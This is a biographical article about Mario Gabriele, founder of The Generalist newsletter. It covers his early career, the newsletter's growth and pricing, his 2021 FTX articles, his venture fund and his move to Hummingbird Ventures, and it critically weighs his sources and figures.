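# Mario Gabriele, founder of The Generalist newsletter and podcast

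## Education and career before the newsletter, as he tells it

Mario Gabriele is a writer and venture investor best known for founding The Generalist, a newsletter of long articles about technology companies and their investors. He started it in August 2019 while working at a venture firm in Brooklyn, quit that job a year later to write full-time, and since 2025 has also hosted an interview podcast of the same name. As of late 2026 he is a partner at Hummingbird Ventures, a firm that started in Belgium and that he had earlier profiled in The Generalist article *The Best Venture Firm You've Never Heard Of*. F4 Fund's investor directory lists him on Hummingbird's investment team.

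### Venture funds and paid newsletters

A venture fund pools money from limited partners, typically institutions and wealthy individuals, to buy shares in young private companies. The limited partners have no say in what the fund buys. The fund's managers pick the companies, hold the shares for years, and pay the limited partners back when a start-up is bought by a bigger company or lists on a stock exchange. Most of the companies return little or nothing, so the fund's return depends on the one or two that grow enormously. A seed round is one of a company's earliest outside investments, made when it may have little more than a prototype. Pre-seed money comes earlier still, and the first larger round after seed is called Series A.

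The managers earn a yearly fee and a share of the profit, called carry. When Gabriele announced his own fund in The Generalist in 2022, he chose the traditional terms of a 2% fee each year for four years and 20% carry. On a $12.25 million fund, the fee comes to $245,000 a year. If such a fund tripled its money, the profit would be $24.5 million and the carry $4.9 million, ignoring fees.

Inside a firm, the partners make the decisions and take most of the carry. The juniors look for companies and do the analysis. Much of a junior's standing depends on deal flow, meaning the promising start-ups he hears about early enough to invest in. This is why so many young investors write in public, since a founder who has read their articles may call them first.

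The Generalist began on Substack, a company that gives writers a website, a mailing system and a way to charge readers by card. Readers sign up to receive each new article by e-mail. The writer can keep everything free or reserve some of it for people who pay by the month or year, and Substack takes 10% of those payments. A thousand readers paying $10 a month can support one writer, since they bring in $120,000 a year, of which the writer keeps $108,000 before card fees and tax.

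### Columbia, Kathmandu and the law firm

Nearly everything on record about Gabriele's life before 2019 comes from Gabriele. Nathan Barry, in *Mario Gabriele*, and Alex Danco, in *The next evolution of the Internet Newsletter*, interviewed him in February 2021. He gave his fullest account in November 2022, in *Narrative with Mario Gabriele*, an episode of Metamuse, a software company's podcast. The one substantial profile, Aakash Gupta's *How Mario Gabriele Disrupted Tech Analysis with The Generalist* (2022), draws on existing interviews and a conversation with Gabriele, so it doesn't independently confirm his account.

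No independent source confirms either of his degrees, his honors or any job title he held before the newsletter. Happenstance's *Mario Gabriele*, an automatically compiled profile, gives precise degree dates, but its paragraph on his education and early jobs cites Gupta's site, which makes it circular. None of this is a reason to think his story is false. It is ordinary and rather self-deprecating, and most of the dates are consistent with each other.

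Gabriele grew up in London and moved to the United States at 18 to study political science at Columbia University. According to Gupta, he arrived in 2008 and graduated summa cum laude. Gabriele told Metamuse that he had planned to become a lawyer and then move into the public sector, which he then believed was how people had an impact on the world. He interned on Capitol Hill and spent many weekends at mock trial competitions in places like Iowa and California. He described himself to Barry as a relentless studier who loved going as deep as he could into subjects he had picked himself.

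Gabriele spent six months studying in Kathmandu, where he had gone with what he calls a passing interest in Buddhism. He found it extremely hard. Poor internet access and the time difference isolated him, and there he first began to suspect that he had inherited his ambitions from other people. He took a few more years to act on the thought.

He went to a law firm anyway, without a law degree. He doesn't name the firm in these interviews. He was drawn by a program that let new graduates do the work of first- and second-year associates, drafting briefs and questions for cross-examination. He worked on one of the first cases over Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and on another about New York's reconstruction after Hurricane Sandy. Sandy struck at the end of October 2012, which fits a start at the firm that year. Gabriele complained that the work was all detail and very little storytelling.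 After he had spent nine months on a case, the parties settled, and the whole thing looked to him like a game of chicken. Gupta instead attributes Gabriele's boredom to his lack of a law degree, which supposedly kept him from stimulating work, but that is hard to reconcile with his drafting questions for cross-examination.

He dodged as much of the work as he could by reading TechCrunch, a news site about start-ups. There he came to believe that the consequential things were happening at technology companies rather than in government or nonprofits.

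### The novel and the kitchen

While at the law firm, Gabriele also signed up for night classes in fiction at New York University. As a teenager, he would write about a hundred pages of a novel and then start a different one. The class led to a workshop with more established authors, where, according to Gupta, each member brought seven pages of a novel every week. Gabriele got up an hour early to write his pages before work. He told Danco that taking the class was probably the most consequential professional decision he had ever made.

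He dates the habit to 2012 and usually says he kept it up for eight years before The Generalist, though counting to August 2019 gives seven. He spent those mornings on a single novel. By March 2022, when he spoke to Anaroth for *Mario Gabriele*, he had written it five or six times and still not published it. He took this as a sign that his "shipping muscle" was weak by default, and said that a weekly public deadline had strengthened it. He credits fiction for the newsletter's style. He told Barry that he very rarely reads nonfiction, and that this helps him stand out as a storyteller among people who write about business.

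After the law firm he took a year off to finish a first draft. He applied to graduate school that year because, he told Metamuse, he needed to be "outwardly doing something". The university admitted him, and he finished the draft. He spent the summer before the course at culinary school and in the kitchen of a modern French restaurant on Fifth Avenue, which had a Michelin star and has since closed.

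Gupta's profile gives a different order, in which Gabriele gives up on law, tries cooking as a new career, finds that he still wants to influence public policy, and only then applies for the master's. The difference matters somewhat, because it makes cooking a failed career change rather than a summer job taken with a university place already in hand. Gabriele's own account is the better one to follow because it is first-hand and specific about the sequence. It also fits the dates, since a law job from 2012, a year of writing and a summer of cooking lead naturally to a course starting in 2014.

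He says he was the lowest-ranking person in the kitchen. He chopped vegetables and assembled elaborate salads and ceviches, and the chef sent back plates that weren't good enough. He remembers the drive of people who stood for eleven, twelve or sixteen hours a day for modest pay, under a charismatic and efficient leader. He has since compared the kitchen to a start-up, adding that he has not met many start-ups as motivated.

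### A master's degree and a start-up without a name

His master's, also at Columbia, was in international development, with a focus on technology and emerging markets. Gabriele describes it as halfway between his old interest in politics and a newer, vaguer one in technology. During the course he spent five or six months in Bogotá working with an incubator, which houses and advises very young companies, and got his first close look at a range of start-ups.

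He also seems to have tried to start a company in graduate school. The only evidence is half a sentence in The Generalist in 2022, where he recalls himself as a "callow grad school entrepreneur bumbling through his first pitches". He doesn't name the company or say what it made, whether he had a partner or how it turned out. He lists the experience among those that taught him that a yes or a no can depend on how well someone tells the story, along with later reading hundreds of pitch decks as an investor.

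### Red Sea Ventures, AND CO and Charge Ventures

Red Sea Ventures is the least certain entry on the list. Scott Birnbaum founded and runs the firm, according to Tech:NYC's *Scott Birnbaum*, and it invests early in consumer and business companies, including the shoe brand Allbirds, the salad chain Sweetgreen and Nest, the home device maker that Google bought. Gupta says Gabriele joined after his master's, around 2016. But when Gabriele told Metamuse the story, he went straight from graduation to AND CO without mentioning Red Sea. He also told Danco that he worked at a software company before going into venture capital.

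Two other remarks by Gabriele support Gupta's version. He told Barry that he had worked at "a few venture firms", and he wrote in The Generalist that he first experienced venture capital in 2016. A short stint or an internship would explain both the date and the omissions, but that is a guess, and he has not given a title or said how long he stayed.

By his account, the first experience surprised him because so many start-ups seemed viable. An investor might meet half a dozen founders in a day whom he could credibly back, so plausibility was no use as a filter. He concluded that an investor should look for a company he could not stop thinking about.

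AND CO was a New York start-up, founded by Leif Abraham and Martin Strutz according to Fiverr, that sold software for freelancers to send invoices, track expenses, draw up contracts and manage projects. Fiverr (2018), a large online marketplace for freelance work, announced on January 24, 2018 that it had bought the company. Gabriele says the sale came "after a couple of years". If he joined after graduating in 2016, he had been there for at most about a year and a half by then, so he is either speaking loosely or referring to the company's age.

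Gabriele's role at AND CO is unclear. He told Danco that he was an "operator", the venture capital term for anyone who works inside a company instead of investing in it, which could mean sales, marketing, product or finance. A later detail supports the connection, since Abraham, by then a founder of the brokerage app Public, was among the limited partners Gabriele named for his fund in 2022. Gupta says only that the job showed Gabriele business software after the consumer brands at Red Sea.

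Gabriele was franker with Barry about what kind of employee he had been. He said he would give a job 90% of his effort and hold back the rest, partly because he wanted it for something of his own and partly out of resentment. He regained the appetite he'd had as a student only when he worked for himself.

He moved from AND CO to Charge Ventures, in 2018 according to Gupta. The AI Summit's *Brett Martin* describes Charge as a Brooklyn fund that makes pre-seed and seed investments, and names Martin as its co-founder. Martin had previously started several technology companies. Gabriele, who worked under him, called him a "fascinating, electric thinker". Gabriele was an investor there, and his remarks about waiting to become a partner suggest he was fairly junior. He liked the job but wanted more time to write than it left him. He tried a written series called The Prologue, which didn't work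 out.

### Why he waited to publish

By this point Gabriele had been writing every morning for six or seven years and working around start-ups for several, but he had published almost nothing about them. People in venture capital commonly tell newcomers to blog, and he told Barry that he had heard this advice and discounted it. He was new, plenty of others were already writing, and he assumed no one would care what he wrote until he knew a lot more and was a partner. In the newsletter's first year he still wondered whether he was qualified to analyze a large public company, because he had never worked at an investment bank or a hedge fund.

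Money also held him back. He had never tried to write novels full-time because he didn't see how he could make a living from it, and he didn't think the kind of writing he wanted to do could be a career. Ben Thompson, whose paid newsletter Stratechery analyzes the strategy of technology companies, was the first person to make him doubt this. Gabriele was startled to realize that writing the newsletter was Thompson's job.

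While Gabriele was at Charge, a former boss prompted him to start writing online by pointing out that he was an investor now and that sharing his thoughts would be useful. Gabriele told Danco, a little sheepishly, that the first purpose was deal flow. He published the first post on Substack in August 2019.

By early 2021 he thought he'd had it backwards. He told Barry that a partner's title may attract readers, but that partners hardly need them, while junior investors do and face far fewer obstacles than they imagine. If he were starting in venture again, he said, he would begin a regular newsletter immediately and accept some weak early issues. A year later he made the same point to Anaroth, saying that plenty of other people are willing to tell you that you lack the experience, so you don't need to tell yourself.

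This is probably sound advice for a junior investor, since a little-read newsletter takes only time, but it is less convincing as a judgment on his own past. He made it a month after he began charging readers, when the money was coming in quickly, and juniors who published early and found no audience don't get interviewed about it. His own explanation of his success also weakens it. He told Metamuse that his timing was luck. He had never read a Substack newsletter before starting one, and within a year the pandemic had people reading far more online, while investors had begun to take solo writers seriously. If he had started in 2016, when he was new to venture capital, he would have had neither advantage and about half as many mornings of practice. Substack didn't open until 2017.

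## The Generalist from 2019 to 2026, from its archive and figures

Gabriele drafted his first post on a plane and published it on August 16, 2019, as "30 Minutes or Less: The Manufactured Urgency of YC Demo Day". Y Combinator (YC) trains batches of very young companies for a few months, and they pitch to investors on Demo Day. According to Aakash Gupta's *How Mario Gabriele Disrupted Tech Analysis with The Generalist*, Gabriele then planned to write every day, but after two days he settled on once a week.

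The newsletter was originally called Brunch Briefing, and its early issues rounded up links and tweets. Gabriele later judged that readers could have got much the same from several other newsletters. He found some of his first subscribers by writing to the heads of venture capital clubs at business schools and offering the newsletter to their members.

In April 2020 he added the RFS 100 (RFS stands for "request for startups"), a Friday email with five ideas for companies that investors and founders hoped someone would build. In May he started the S-1 Club, gathering a group to analyze each big S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. An S-1 often gives outsiders their first detailed look at a company's accounts. Through the club he learned that far more people wanted to read about a particular company than about a general idea, and by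 early 2022 he expected company pieces to stay at 75% or more of his output.

On August 16, 2020, exactly a year after the first post, Gabriele announced that he was going full-time and published a 62-page plan. He told Barry that he had written a business plan and recruited advisers partly to convince himself that he wasn't crazy and that the math more or less added up.

### How he made an article

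By late 2021 an article often ran to 10,000 words and took Gabriele 50 to 60 hours, by his account. He booked calls with experts the week before. He spent most of Monday and Tuesday on research, outlined on Wednesday, and then wrote until he published on Sunday, with no days off. He looked for one concept that would explain the subject in an unusual way, but admitted that he usually had only a few days to think hard about it. His pace was about 180 words an hour, including research, which is quick for work he wanted to be definitive.

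Gabriele used "multiplayer pieces" to cover subjects he didn't know well enough to write about alone. For one on technology in Africa, he recruited ten people who were building companies or funds there. He told Danco how the method worked for a piece on DoorDash, the food delivery company. The group included a former general manager of DoorDash's New York operations, a former executive with long experience of grocery delivery, a writer who had shown how DoorDash lost money on individual orders, and a marketing professor known for detailed analyses of customer data. They compared views on a call and divided up the sections, then wrote in a shared Google document and commented on each other's parts. Gabriele filled the gaps left by people who got busy and rewrote the piece in a single voice. Afterwards the group discussed its findings on a public call.

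Contributors who liked the result also sent it to their own followers, so a piece with ten authors could reach ten audiences. But people who know a market from the inside usually have money or friends in it, and a single voice makes it harder for readers to tell whose opinion is whose. Gabriele's practice of keeping sources anonymous by default has the same problem, though he says, plausibly, that it gets people to tell him more.

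In 2020 Gabriele and a co-author wrote about "compounders", companies that keep growing year after year. By his account, a $6 billion hedge fund threatened in October to sue him, apparently believing that it owned the idea and even phrases like "good to great", the title of a 2001 business bestseller. He was earning nothing at the time. He tried several times to settle the matter amicably, then found a media lawyer who worked for free. He says only that it ended happily. The fund's side is not on record. Gupta at one point calls the dispute a lawsuit, but Gabriele describes only a threat.

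### Subscribers

All the audience figures come from Gabriele or his interviewers. The latest, from *Reality is Story-Shaped*, Dialectic's notes to a 2026 podcast interview, includes listeners as well as readers, so it isn't quite comparable with the others.

| Date | Audience | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | about 5,000 | Gabriele |
| November 3, 2020 | 13,000 | Gupta |
| February 2021 | 27,147 | Gabriele, to Barry |
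| Fall 2021 | 41,000 | Gabriele |
| Early 2022 | 53,000 | Gupta |
| 2026 | over 160,000, with listeners | Dialectic |

Gabriele described the rise from 5,000 to 41,000 as one year's growth, which would require about 19% a month. But he gave his usual rate as 15%, falling to 4% in the summer of 2021, and even twelve months at 15% would have brought him only to about 27,000. He was probably rounding the dates. The interview with the 41,000 figure also mentions income from a sale in October 2021, which makes the period at least fourteen months and the rate about 16%.

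Growth also slowed over time, which the average doesn't show. The list grew by about 44% a month in the eleven weeks after he went full-time, by about 22% a month from then until February 2021, and by less than 6% a month over the following year. Small lists are easier to double, and the first two periods fell during the pandemic. But nearly all of the fast growth also came before he began charging readers at the end of January 2021.

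Gabriele said 2.3% of his free audience had converted to paid, or about 940 people out of 41,000. He had heard of newsletters reaching 8 to 10%, and attributed the gap to the breadth of his subjects. A newsletter about everything in technology is harder to sell than one readers need for a particular job.

### Charging, not charging, and charging again

The Generalist was free for its first seventeen months. Gabriele moved it off Substack, partly to avoid the 10% fee, and opened paid membership on his own website on January 24, 2021. Membership cost $19 a month, or $642 for five years. In the first month he took in 85 to 90% of the best annual salary he had ever earned. Much of that came from members paying for five years up front, as he pointed out to Barry, and the monthly plans brought in about 5% of that salary each month.

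Members got access to a private forum and four Sunday briefings a month, compared with one for free readers. The S-1 Club stayed free because its contributors wanted people to read their views, and putting them behind a paywall seemed unfair. Gabriele sold sponsorships on those issues instead.

Challenged on charging more than The Economist, Gabriele asked Danco when The Economist had last introduced him to a new colleague. For readers who doubted they would open every issue, he argued that a newsletter's value is uneven. Several issues may be worth nothing to a reader, and then one gives them the idea for a company, or someone they meet through the community leads them to a good investment. This argument is convenient for the seller, since no number of dull issues can count against it. He also rejected Danco's suggestion that the best writing online was now free. "Free is not better. Free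 is bigger," he said, and admitted that he was biased.

At the start of 2022, he made all the articles free and charged only for the community. He told Gupta that the paywall capped growth and that he could never predict which article would bring in new readers. His free article on the investment firm Tiger Global had just become his biggest yet. Sponsors would pay more as the audience grew, while few employers would reimburse a subscription to such a general newsletter. He said cancellations stayed in the low single digits.

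In between, Gabriele experimented with NFTs, blockchain entries that record who owns a digital item. In October 2021, a week after writing about the largest NFT marketplace, he published "NFTs that Think" and sold a collection of digital foxes. The first sale raised $150,000.

The sale explains two figures for 2021 that seem to conflict. In September Gabriele reported that three-quarters of revenue came from subscriptions. Later that fall an interviewer put the year's revenue at $300,000, from subscriptions, sponsors and NFTs. If half of that came from the fox NFTs and three-quarters of the rest from subscriptions, subscriptions brought in about $112,500, less than two-fifths of the total. That estimate looks a little low, because Gabriele had guessed at launch that 10 to 20% of members were buying the five-year plan. At 10%, those members alone would have paid about $60,000, leaving the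 other 850 or so paying only about $62 each.

The newsletter was back on Substack by January 2024, and Torenberg (2024) directed his podcast listeners there in *Mapping the Tech Writing Ecosystem*. Gabriele has since put articles behind a paywall again. Sidestack's undated directory entry, *The Generalist*, lists a price of $22 a month or $220 a year, with over 119,000 free subscribers and at least 1,000 paying ones. A thousand annual subscriptions would bring in $220,000 a year before Substack's cut. Reletter's directory entry, also titled *The Generalist*, lists 297 issues and a second author, Joseph Rachman.

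Newsletter Examples' *How The Generalist's recurring revenue jumped ~20% in one week* credits one of the few documented jumps in subscription income to "The Future 50", a list of promising start-ups nominated by investors. That is awkward for a writer who built his reputation on long narratives, though those narratives may well be why readers trusted the list.

### The case for depth, and FTX

Gabriele says he has never thought of himself as a reporter and would take no pleasure in breaking a 200-word story. He compares his work to equity research, the long reports that analysts write on listed companies. He told Danco that his model was The New Yorker, which he admired as a "contemporary historian" that often stands a little apart from the most talked-about stories. In the fall of 2021, he was confident that his series on FTX would belong on any short reading list about the company.

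Gabriele chose to write about FTX after his growth slumped in the summer of 2021. Readers wanted crypto, and he adjusted his subjects to suit. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also co-founded Alameda Research, a trading firm that did business on the exchange. Gabriele published three articles on FTX that August. They totaled 36,000 words, according to Gilbert and Rosenthal (2021) in *FTX (with Sam Bankman-Fried & Mario Gabriele)*, a podcast episode he guest-hosted at their invitation.

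Bankman-Fried agreed to a call with Gabriele within minutes of a chat on Twitter, and FTX gave him internal figures on its users, trading volume, revenue and costs. An early investor let him publish the memo it wrote before investing. In the second part, Gabriele wrote that he had promised nothing in exchange for this access and that FTX had not asked for assurances about tone (The Generalist, 2021).

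In *FTX Trilogy, Part 1*, Gabriele (2021) introduced Bankman-Fried as "a rare executive". But the article also included a warning from someone who knew FTX and Alameda in their early days. The gap between buying and selling prices on FTX was so narrow that this person didn't see how Alameda could be making money, and thought it was either subsidizing the exchange or getting some advantage over other customers. Gabriele wrote that none of this was illegal and that the two firms seemed to be growing apart. He thought Bankman-Fried understood his risks so well that it was "hard to visualize a truly catastrophic gaffe".

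In a section of the second part on how FTX might implode, Gabriele considered regulators, a public relations disaster and a shift in the crypto market, but not the possibility that customers' money was missing. He was reassured that Alameda's share of trading on FTX had dropped from about 45% at the start of 2020 to 5% in June 2021, but that figure measures how much Alameda traded, not how much it might owe. He concluded that FTX was well capitalized and in many respects undervalued. In the third part, *The Future Vision of FTX*, Gabriele (2021) considered whether FTX should buy Reddit.

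Some of the numbers are inconsistent. In one passage he put customers' trading volume at $818 billion a month. The daily average he gave later, $10.9 billion, comes to about $327 billion a month, and the volume per employee, multiplied by 82 employees, comes to about $221 billion. Counting both the buyer and the seller in every trade would double a total, which still isn't enough to close the gap. He also put the $18 billion valuation at 18 times annualized revenue, but his own revenue figure of $803 million makes it 22 times. An equity analyst would have asked the company about these discrepancies, though none of them points to fraud.

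FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, as Wiblin (2022) said when he reintroduced his earlier interview with its founder, Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence, according to Citation Needed's *The FTX Files*. Customers' deposits had gone into Alameda's accounts.

Other sources support Gabriele's revenue figures for FTX. Both sides at the trial agreed that FTX had been a real business with revenue of roughly $1 billion in 2021, according to the Washington Post. Fortune (2022) published figures from leaked spreadsheets that FTX had used to raise money, which showed revenue of $15 million for 2019 and $87 million for 2020. Gabriele's daily averages for those years imply annual revenue of $14.8 million and $87 million. He seems to have seen much the same numbers as the investors, who put in nearly $2 billion based on what Fortune called "homespun Excel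 files".

Gabriele did not have FTX's balance sheet. He wrote that his information about it was limited and gave the company's daily expenses instead, which were well below its revenue. Those figures suggest that FTX was profitable, but they can't show where the deposits were. A balance sheet would have been more useful than a longer article, but FTX decided which documents he got.

Gabriele wrote in the first part that executives who know they are being profiled will try to influence the writer, and that he was particularly worried about this with Bankman-Fried. Michael Lewis, a far more experienced author, had extraordinary access for his book on FTX and still "got played by his own protagonist", according to the headline of Roberts (2023), *‘Going Infinite’ review*.

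Gabriele has left the articles up, with a note saying they show his thinking, and the market's, at the time. Four days after the bankruptcy he published *The Casino and the Genie* (Gabriele, 2022), a reflection that only paying subscribers can now read. In 2026 he told Dialectic that he grows suspicious when people tell their own story too neatly, and wonders what they have cut. He was speaking generally, but his remark fairly describes what went wrong in 2021.

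### "No Rivals"

His best-known recent work, "No Rivals", is about Founders Fund, the venture firm led by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. The first part, "The Prophet", appeared on June 12, 2025, and the second, "The Disciples", on June 19, according to The Generalist's archive. In the first, Gabriele credits "wanting differently" for the firm's rise to the top of Silicon Valley. In the second, he presents Thiel as a singular judge of talent rather than a manager, and says his unorthodox team went on one of the hottest streaks in venture capital.

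The first part has 536 likes, against 400 for his 2023 profile of Hummingbird. The second has 189, so many people who liked the first part either didn't read the second or didn't click like on it. Dialectic called the work definitive and nearly book-length, and took from it the lesson that a person should find one comparative advantage and organize everything around it. Gabriele now says that he prefers influence to popularity, even if it means a smaller audience, and that he aims each year to write one piece far better than his previous best.

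Gabriele's in-depth approach suits Founders Fund better than it suited FTX. Founders Fund was about twenty years old in 2025, and many of its early investments had already succeeded or failed, so a writer lost little by covering it late. FTX was 26 months old when Gabriele wrote about it, and the most important fact was still hidden. But he explains both companies in much the same way, through the unusual mind of the man in charge, and that explanation is hard to test on a successful company. Plenty of investors have wanted something different from everyone else and lost their money, and an account of Founders Fund alone can't show what set Thiel apart from them.

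## Investing, from fund and firm documents

Gabriele made his first start-up investment in 2016, three years before he started the newsletter. He wrote in The Generalist that he had backed 17 companies by the time he announced his own fund in 2022. He backed some as an angel, with his own money, and others as a scout, someone who invests small sums for a venture firm, usually for a share of any profit. He named 14 of the companies, including the fundraising platform AngelList, the coffee chain Blank Street, the crypto wallet Phantom and the health start-up Levels, but did not give the amounts invested.

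NFX's *Investing Profile* of Gabriele, a directory entry, lists an investment range of $5,000 to $50,000 and a typical investment of $25,000. At $25,000 each, 17 investments would total $425,000. But the entry also lists his current fund size as $95 million, far from any figure he has published, so its other numbers may be wrong too.

One of the 14 was Sweetgreen, which Red Sea Ventures had also backed. This overlap is further, though weak, evidence that Gabriele worked at the firm. He invested through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that pools several people's money for a single investment.

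### Generalist Capital

Gabriele raised $12.25 million for his fund, Generalist Capital, against a target of $10 million. He planned to invest in about 20 companies over 18 months, mostly at the seed stage, with a first check of about $300,000 and more later for those that grew. He set aside a quarter of the fund for mature companies that he thought too exceptional to ignore. He expected about half of the investments to involve crypto, and his other main interests were financial technology and emerging markets.

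The announcement gives percentages rather than a budget. If 15 of the 20 companies were young and five were mature, the money would divide roughly like this, before legal and accounting costs:

| Use | Amount | Share of fund |
|---|---|---|
| Management fees, 2% a year for four years | $0.98 million | 8% |
| First checks to 15 young companies | $4.5 million | 37% |
| Later checks to the same companies | $3.71 million | 30% |
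| Five mature companies | $3.06 million | 25% |

That works out to about $610,000 for each mature company. His first two investments, in an early crypto company and a more mature business software firm, totaled about $750,000, which roughly fits the plan. He said it was too early to name the companies.

Twenty is a small number of companies for a seed fund. Gabriele's main argument for holding so few was that a huge success does little for a fund that owns only a sliver of it. Suppose $300,000 buys 3% of a young company, and later investors dilute that to 1.5%. The company then has to sell for about $817 million for that one stake to pay back the entire fund. If he had spread the same money over 60 companies at $100,000 each, a company would have to sell for about $2.45 billion to do the same.

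He also wanted to know the founders well and have time to help them. An institutional investor had warned him that new managers spend too fast. He expected start-up prices to fall further in the coming months, which was another reason to go slowly.

Gabriele admitted that he might pick twenty failures and miss every winner, writing that "a meaningful percentage of $0 is still $0". If one seed company in twenty becomes a great success and he chooses no better than chance, a portfolio of 20 has a 36% chance of including none, compared with 5% for a portfolio of 60. The plan therefore makes sense only if he can pick well, and in 2022 he had little evidence that he could. He also worried about following his own rules too rigidly, for instance by turning down a company he loved because he had already invested that month.

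### The case for stories

Gabriele offered to help founders with their companies' stories. He believed that a strong story draws investors, employees and customers to a company, and that he could help founders find and spread theirs. By then the newsletter had more than 60,000 readers, and he hoped to use its network to support the companies he backed. He also coined "Mario's Law": storytelling is more important than you think, even when you take Mario's Law into account. The wording is a joke adapted from a programmers' maxim about the size of the software economy, but he meant the point seriously.

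Gabriele's evidence came mostly from companies he had studied, many of which he had picked because they were doing well. FTX had a wonderful story too, and it drew in investors, customers and Gabriele himself. A story can also help a start-up raise its next round at a higher price without improving the business. An early investor's stake can then look more valuable on paper for years before anyone finds out what it will sell for.

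Gabriele's own story attracted money from limited partners including Marc Andreessen and Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, David Vélez of the Brazilian bank Nubank, and Henrique Dubugras of Brex, which sells corporate cards and finance software. David Rosenthal, who had invited him to guest-host the FTX podcast episode, also invested. Gabriele said the group still needed more women. He then opened a few more places to readers who met the legal test for wealthy or experienced investors, giving priority to paying members and people who would make the group more diverse.

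### Four years of results

In February 2026, Gabriele (2026) reported in *Lessons of a First-Time Fund Manager* that the fund had finished making new investments. He now called it a $15 million fund, and the readers' places probably explain the difference. Investing had taken roughly 44 months instead of 18, from late April 2022 to about the start of 2026. One of his lessons is that managers should find their own pace, even if they take twice the usual 18 to 24 months or more.

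At the last update to its limited partners, Generalist Capital ranked in the top 10 to 15% of funds that began investing in the same year. Gabriele didn't give a multiple or an annual return, or say whose data he used for the comparison. At four years old, a seed fund usually consists mostly of unsold shares, so the ranking depends on what other investors last paid for shares in the same companies. Gabriele wrote that a fund takes about six years to settle into its final quartile, and that it will probably take another six to ten years to learn how promising his portfolio is. He added that he has "achieved little."

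Several of the lessons read like corrections of his younger self. A first-time manager should be extremely skeptical of early urges to invest, because he is probably too keen to prove himself to his backers. If he chases a trend he isn't positioned to invest in, he could waste an entire fund on second- and third-rate AI companies. He should also fight for every dollar he can invest in a good deal. An extra $10,000 in a company that grows a hundredfold brings in $1 million, a fifteenth of a $15 million fund.

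In 2022 Gabriele wanted a small portfolio partly so that he could give founders "proactive help". By 2026 he was telling investors to answer honestly when a founder asks for advice, but to remember that they have 0.01% of the founder's context. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because helping founders tell a story is different from telling them how to run the company. But the later view is humbler about what an investor can do, and it is close to Hummingbird's.

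He also says the best investors can often explain an investment in little more than a sentence, and he grows more suspicious as the explanation gets longer. He told Dialectic that "this founder is insanely good" can be a deep answer. This is surprising from someone who writes 10,000-word articles about companies. A long rationale can hide a weak case, but it leaves claims that someone can check later. If a company fails, an investor whose only recorded reason was "insanely good" can learn very little from it about where he went wrong.

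### How Hummingbird picks founders

Gabriele first dealt with Hummingbird in the spring of 2022, when he pitched Generalist Capital to Nomads, the Hummingbird arm that invests in other people's funds. Over three conversations, its team kept asking what he meant, then questioning his answers in the same way, and he was by turns annoyed, intrigued and engrossed. The team turned him down, as he disclosed in his profile of the firm, published in The Generalist on December 3, 2023, after more than four months of research and interviews with nearly twenty people.

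Barend Van den Brande founded Hummingbird in 2010, after nine years of running a more conventional fund that by his account barely returned its investors' money. He had concluded that the founder accounts for 80% of a start-up's success. The firm invests in about one in a thousand of the companies it looks at and holds fewer than 20 positions per fund. At the time of the profile, Van den Brande and his fellow managing partner, Firat Ileri, had to agree on every investment. When a company they believe in nearly runs out of money, they often invest more, and Van den Brande attributes half of the firm's returns to these follow-up investments. Hummingbird invested a total of about $5 million in Peak Games, a Turkish mobile game company, and got back $276 million when Zynga bought Peak in 2020.

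According to The Generalist, Hummingbird looks for two things in a founder: an experience of trauma, and neurodiversity in the clinical sense, particularly some degree of autism. Its investors ask candidates about their childhoods and schooling, and about the first big decision that their friends and family thought foolish. Gabriele found considerable merit in the theory. He cited the difficult childhoods of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs, and research that found people raised in the areas worst hit by China's Great Famine were the most likely to become entrepreneurs.

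That evidence is weaker than he made it sound. The famine research is about who starts a business, but an investor needs to know whose business will succeed. Gates, Musk and Jobs all succeeded, and the evidence includes no failed founders for comparison. Gabriele has since made the claim harder to test. In Dialectic's summary of his views, even founders who describe a perfect childhood reveal fractures on closer inspection, so a happy childhood no longer counts as a counterexample. Forbes has also put the childhood trauma criterion in a headline, so founders can tailor their stories to it before they meet him.

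Two cases in the profile show how hard it is to judge founders, even for people who do it well. Van den Brande once asked Demet Mutlu, who was about to start an online shop in Turkey, how she would reach $100 million in sales in her first year. She answered, "Because I will." She was just the kind of founder he had been looking for, but he didn't invest, and her company, Trendyol, was later valued at $15 billion. The founders of Gram Games, another Turkish studio, each spent hours criticizing the other two in front of him. He told Ileri to report the investment to their backers as a loss, but Zynga bought Gram in 2018 for more than $250 million.

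Hummingbird's returns are strong, though the published figures don't match. Gabriele reviewed the firm's documents and reported that each of its first three funds was worth more than ten times what investors had paid in, after fees, and had already paid out more than 7.5 times. Two years later, Martin (2025) reported in a Forbes article, *These VCs' Winning Investment Strategy*, that the third fund, raised in 2016, had paid out only 0.7 times and still held investments worth another 5.3 times. A payout ratio can hardly fall that far, since investors already have the cash, so the most likely explanation is that the two writers number the funds differently. Martin also quotes Beezer Clarkson, who leads fund investments at Sapphire Ventures and calls the record "unquestionably strong". BillionToOne, a maker of genetic tests that Gabriele had picked out as a possible next big success for the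 firm, went public in November 2025. Hummingbird's 16% stake was worth $745 million the following month.

### Joining the firm

Gabriele became a partner in 2026. Dialectic, which interviewed him that April, says he had joined "earlier this year". *Mario Gabriele*, an online profile by YesPress, says he joined as a venture partner by January 2025 and became a full partner in March 2026. Both can be right, because a venture partner usually has a looser, often part-time tie to a firm, and an interviewer might count only the full partnership as joining. But YesPress gives no source for either date and is careless elsewhere, wrongly crediting all of the newsletter's 2021 revenue to paid subscriptions. If the 2025 date is correct, Gabriele already had a role at one venture firm when he published "No Rivals", his admiring history of another.

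Hummingbird was much bigger when Gabriele joined it than when he profiled it. The firm announced $800 million of new funds in March 2026 and closed them within a week, according to Everything Startups' database entry *Hummingbird Ventures*. That is more than it had raised in total by the end of 2023, when Gabriele praised its discipline about size. At that time, Nomads avoided managers with more than $250 million because it is very hard to multiply that much money by ten. A tenfold return on $800 million is $8 billion, nearly eleven times the value of the stake in BillionToOne.

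His reasons for giving up some of his independence for this are unclear. He discussed them with Dialectic, but the published notes list only the topic. One practical attraction was scale, since Hummingbird led a $15 million round for BillionToOne in 2019, as much as Gabriele's whole fund. Generalist Capital had also just finished investing, and its four years of fees were about to run out if they began when the investing did. He may also simply agree with his new colleagues, whose approach he had been recommending to founders since 2023.

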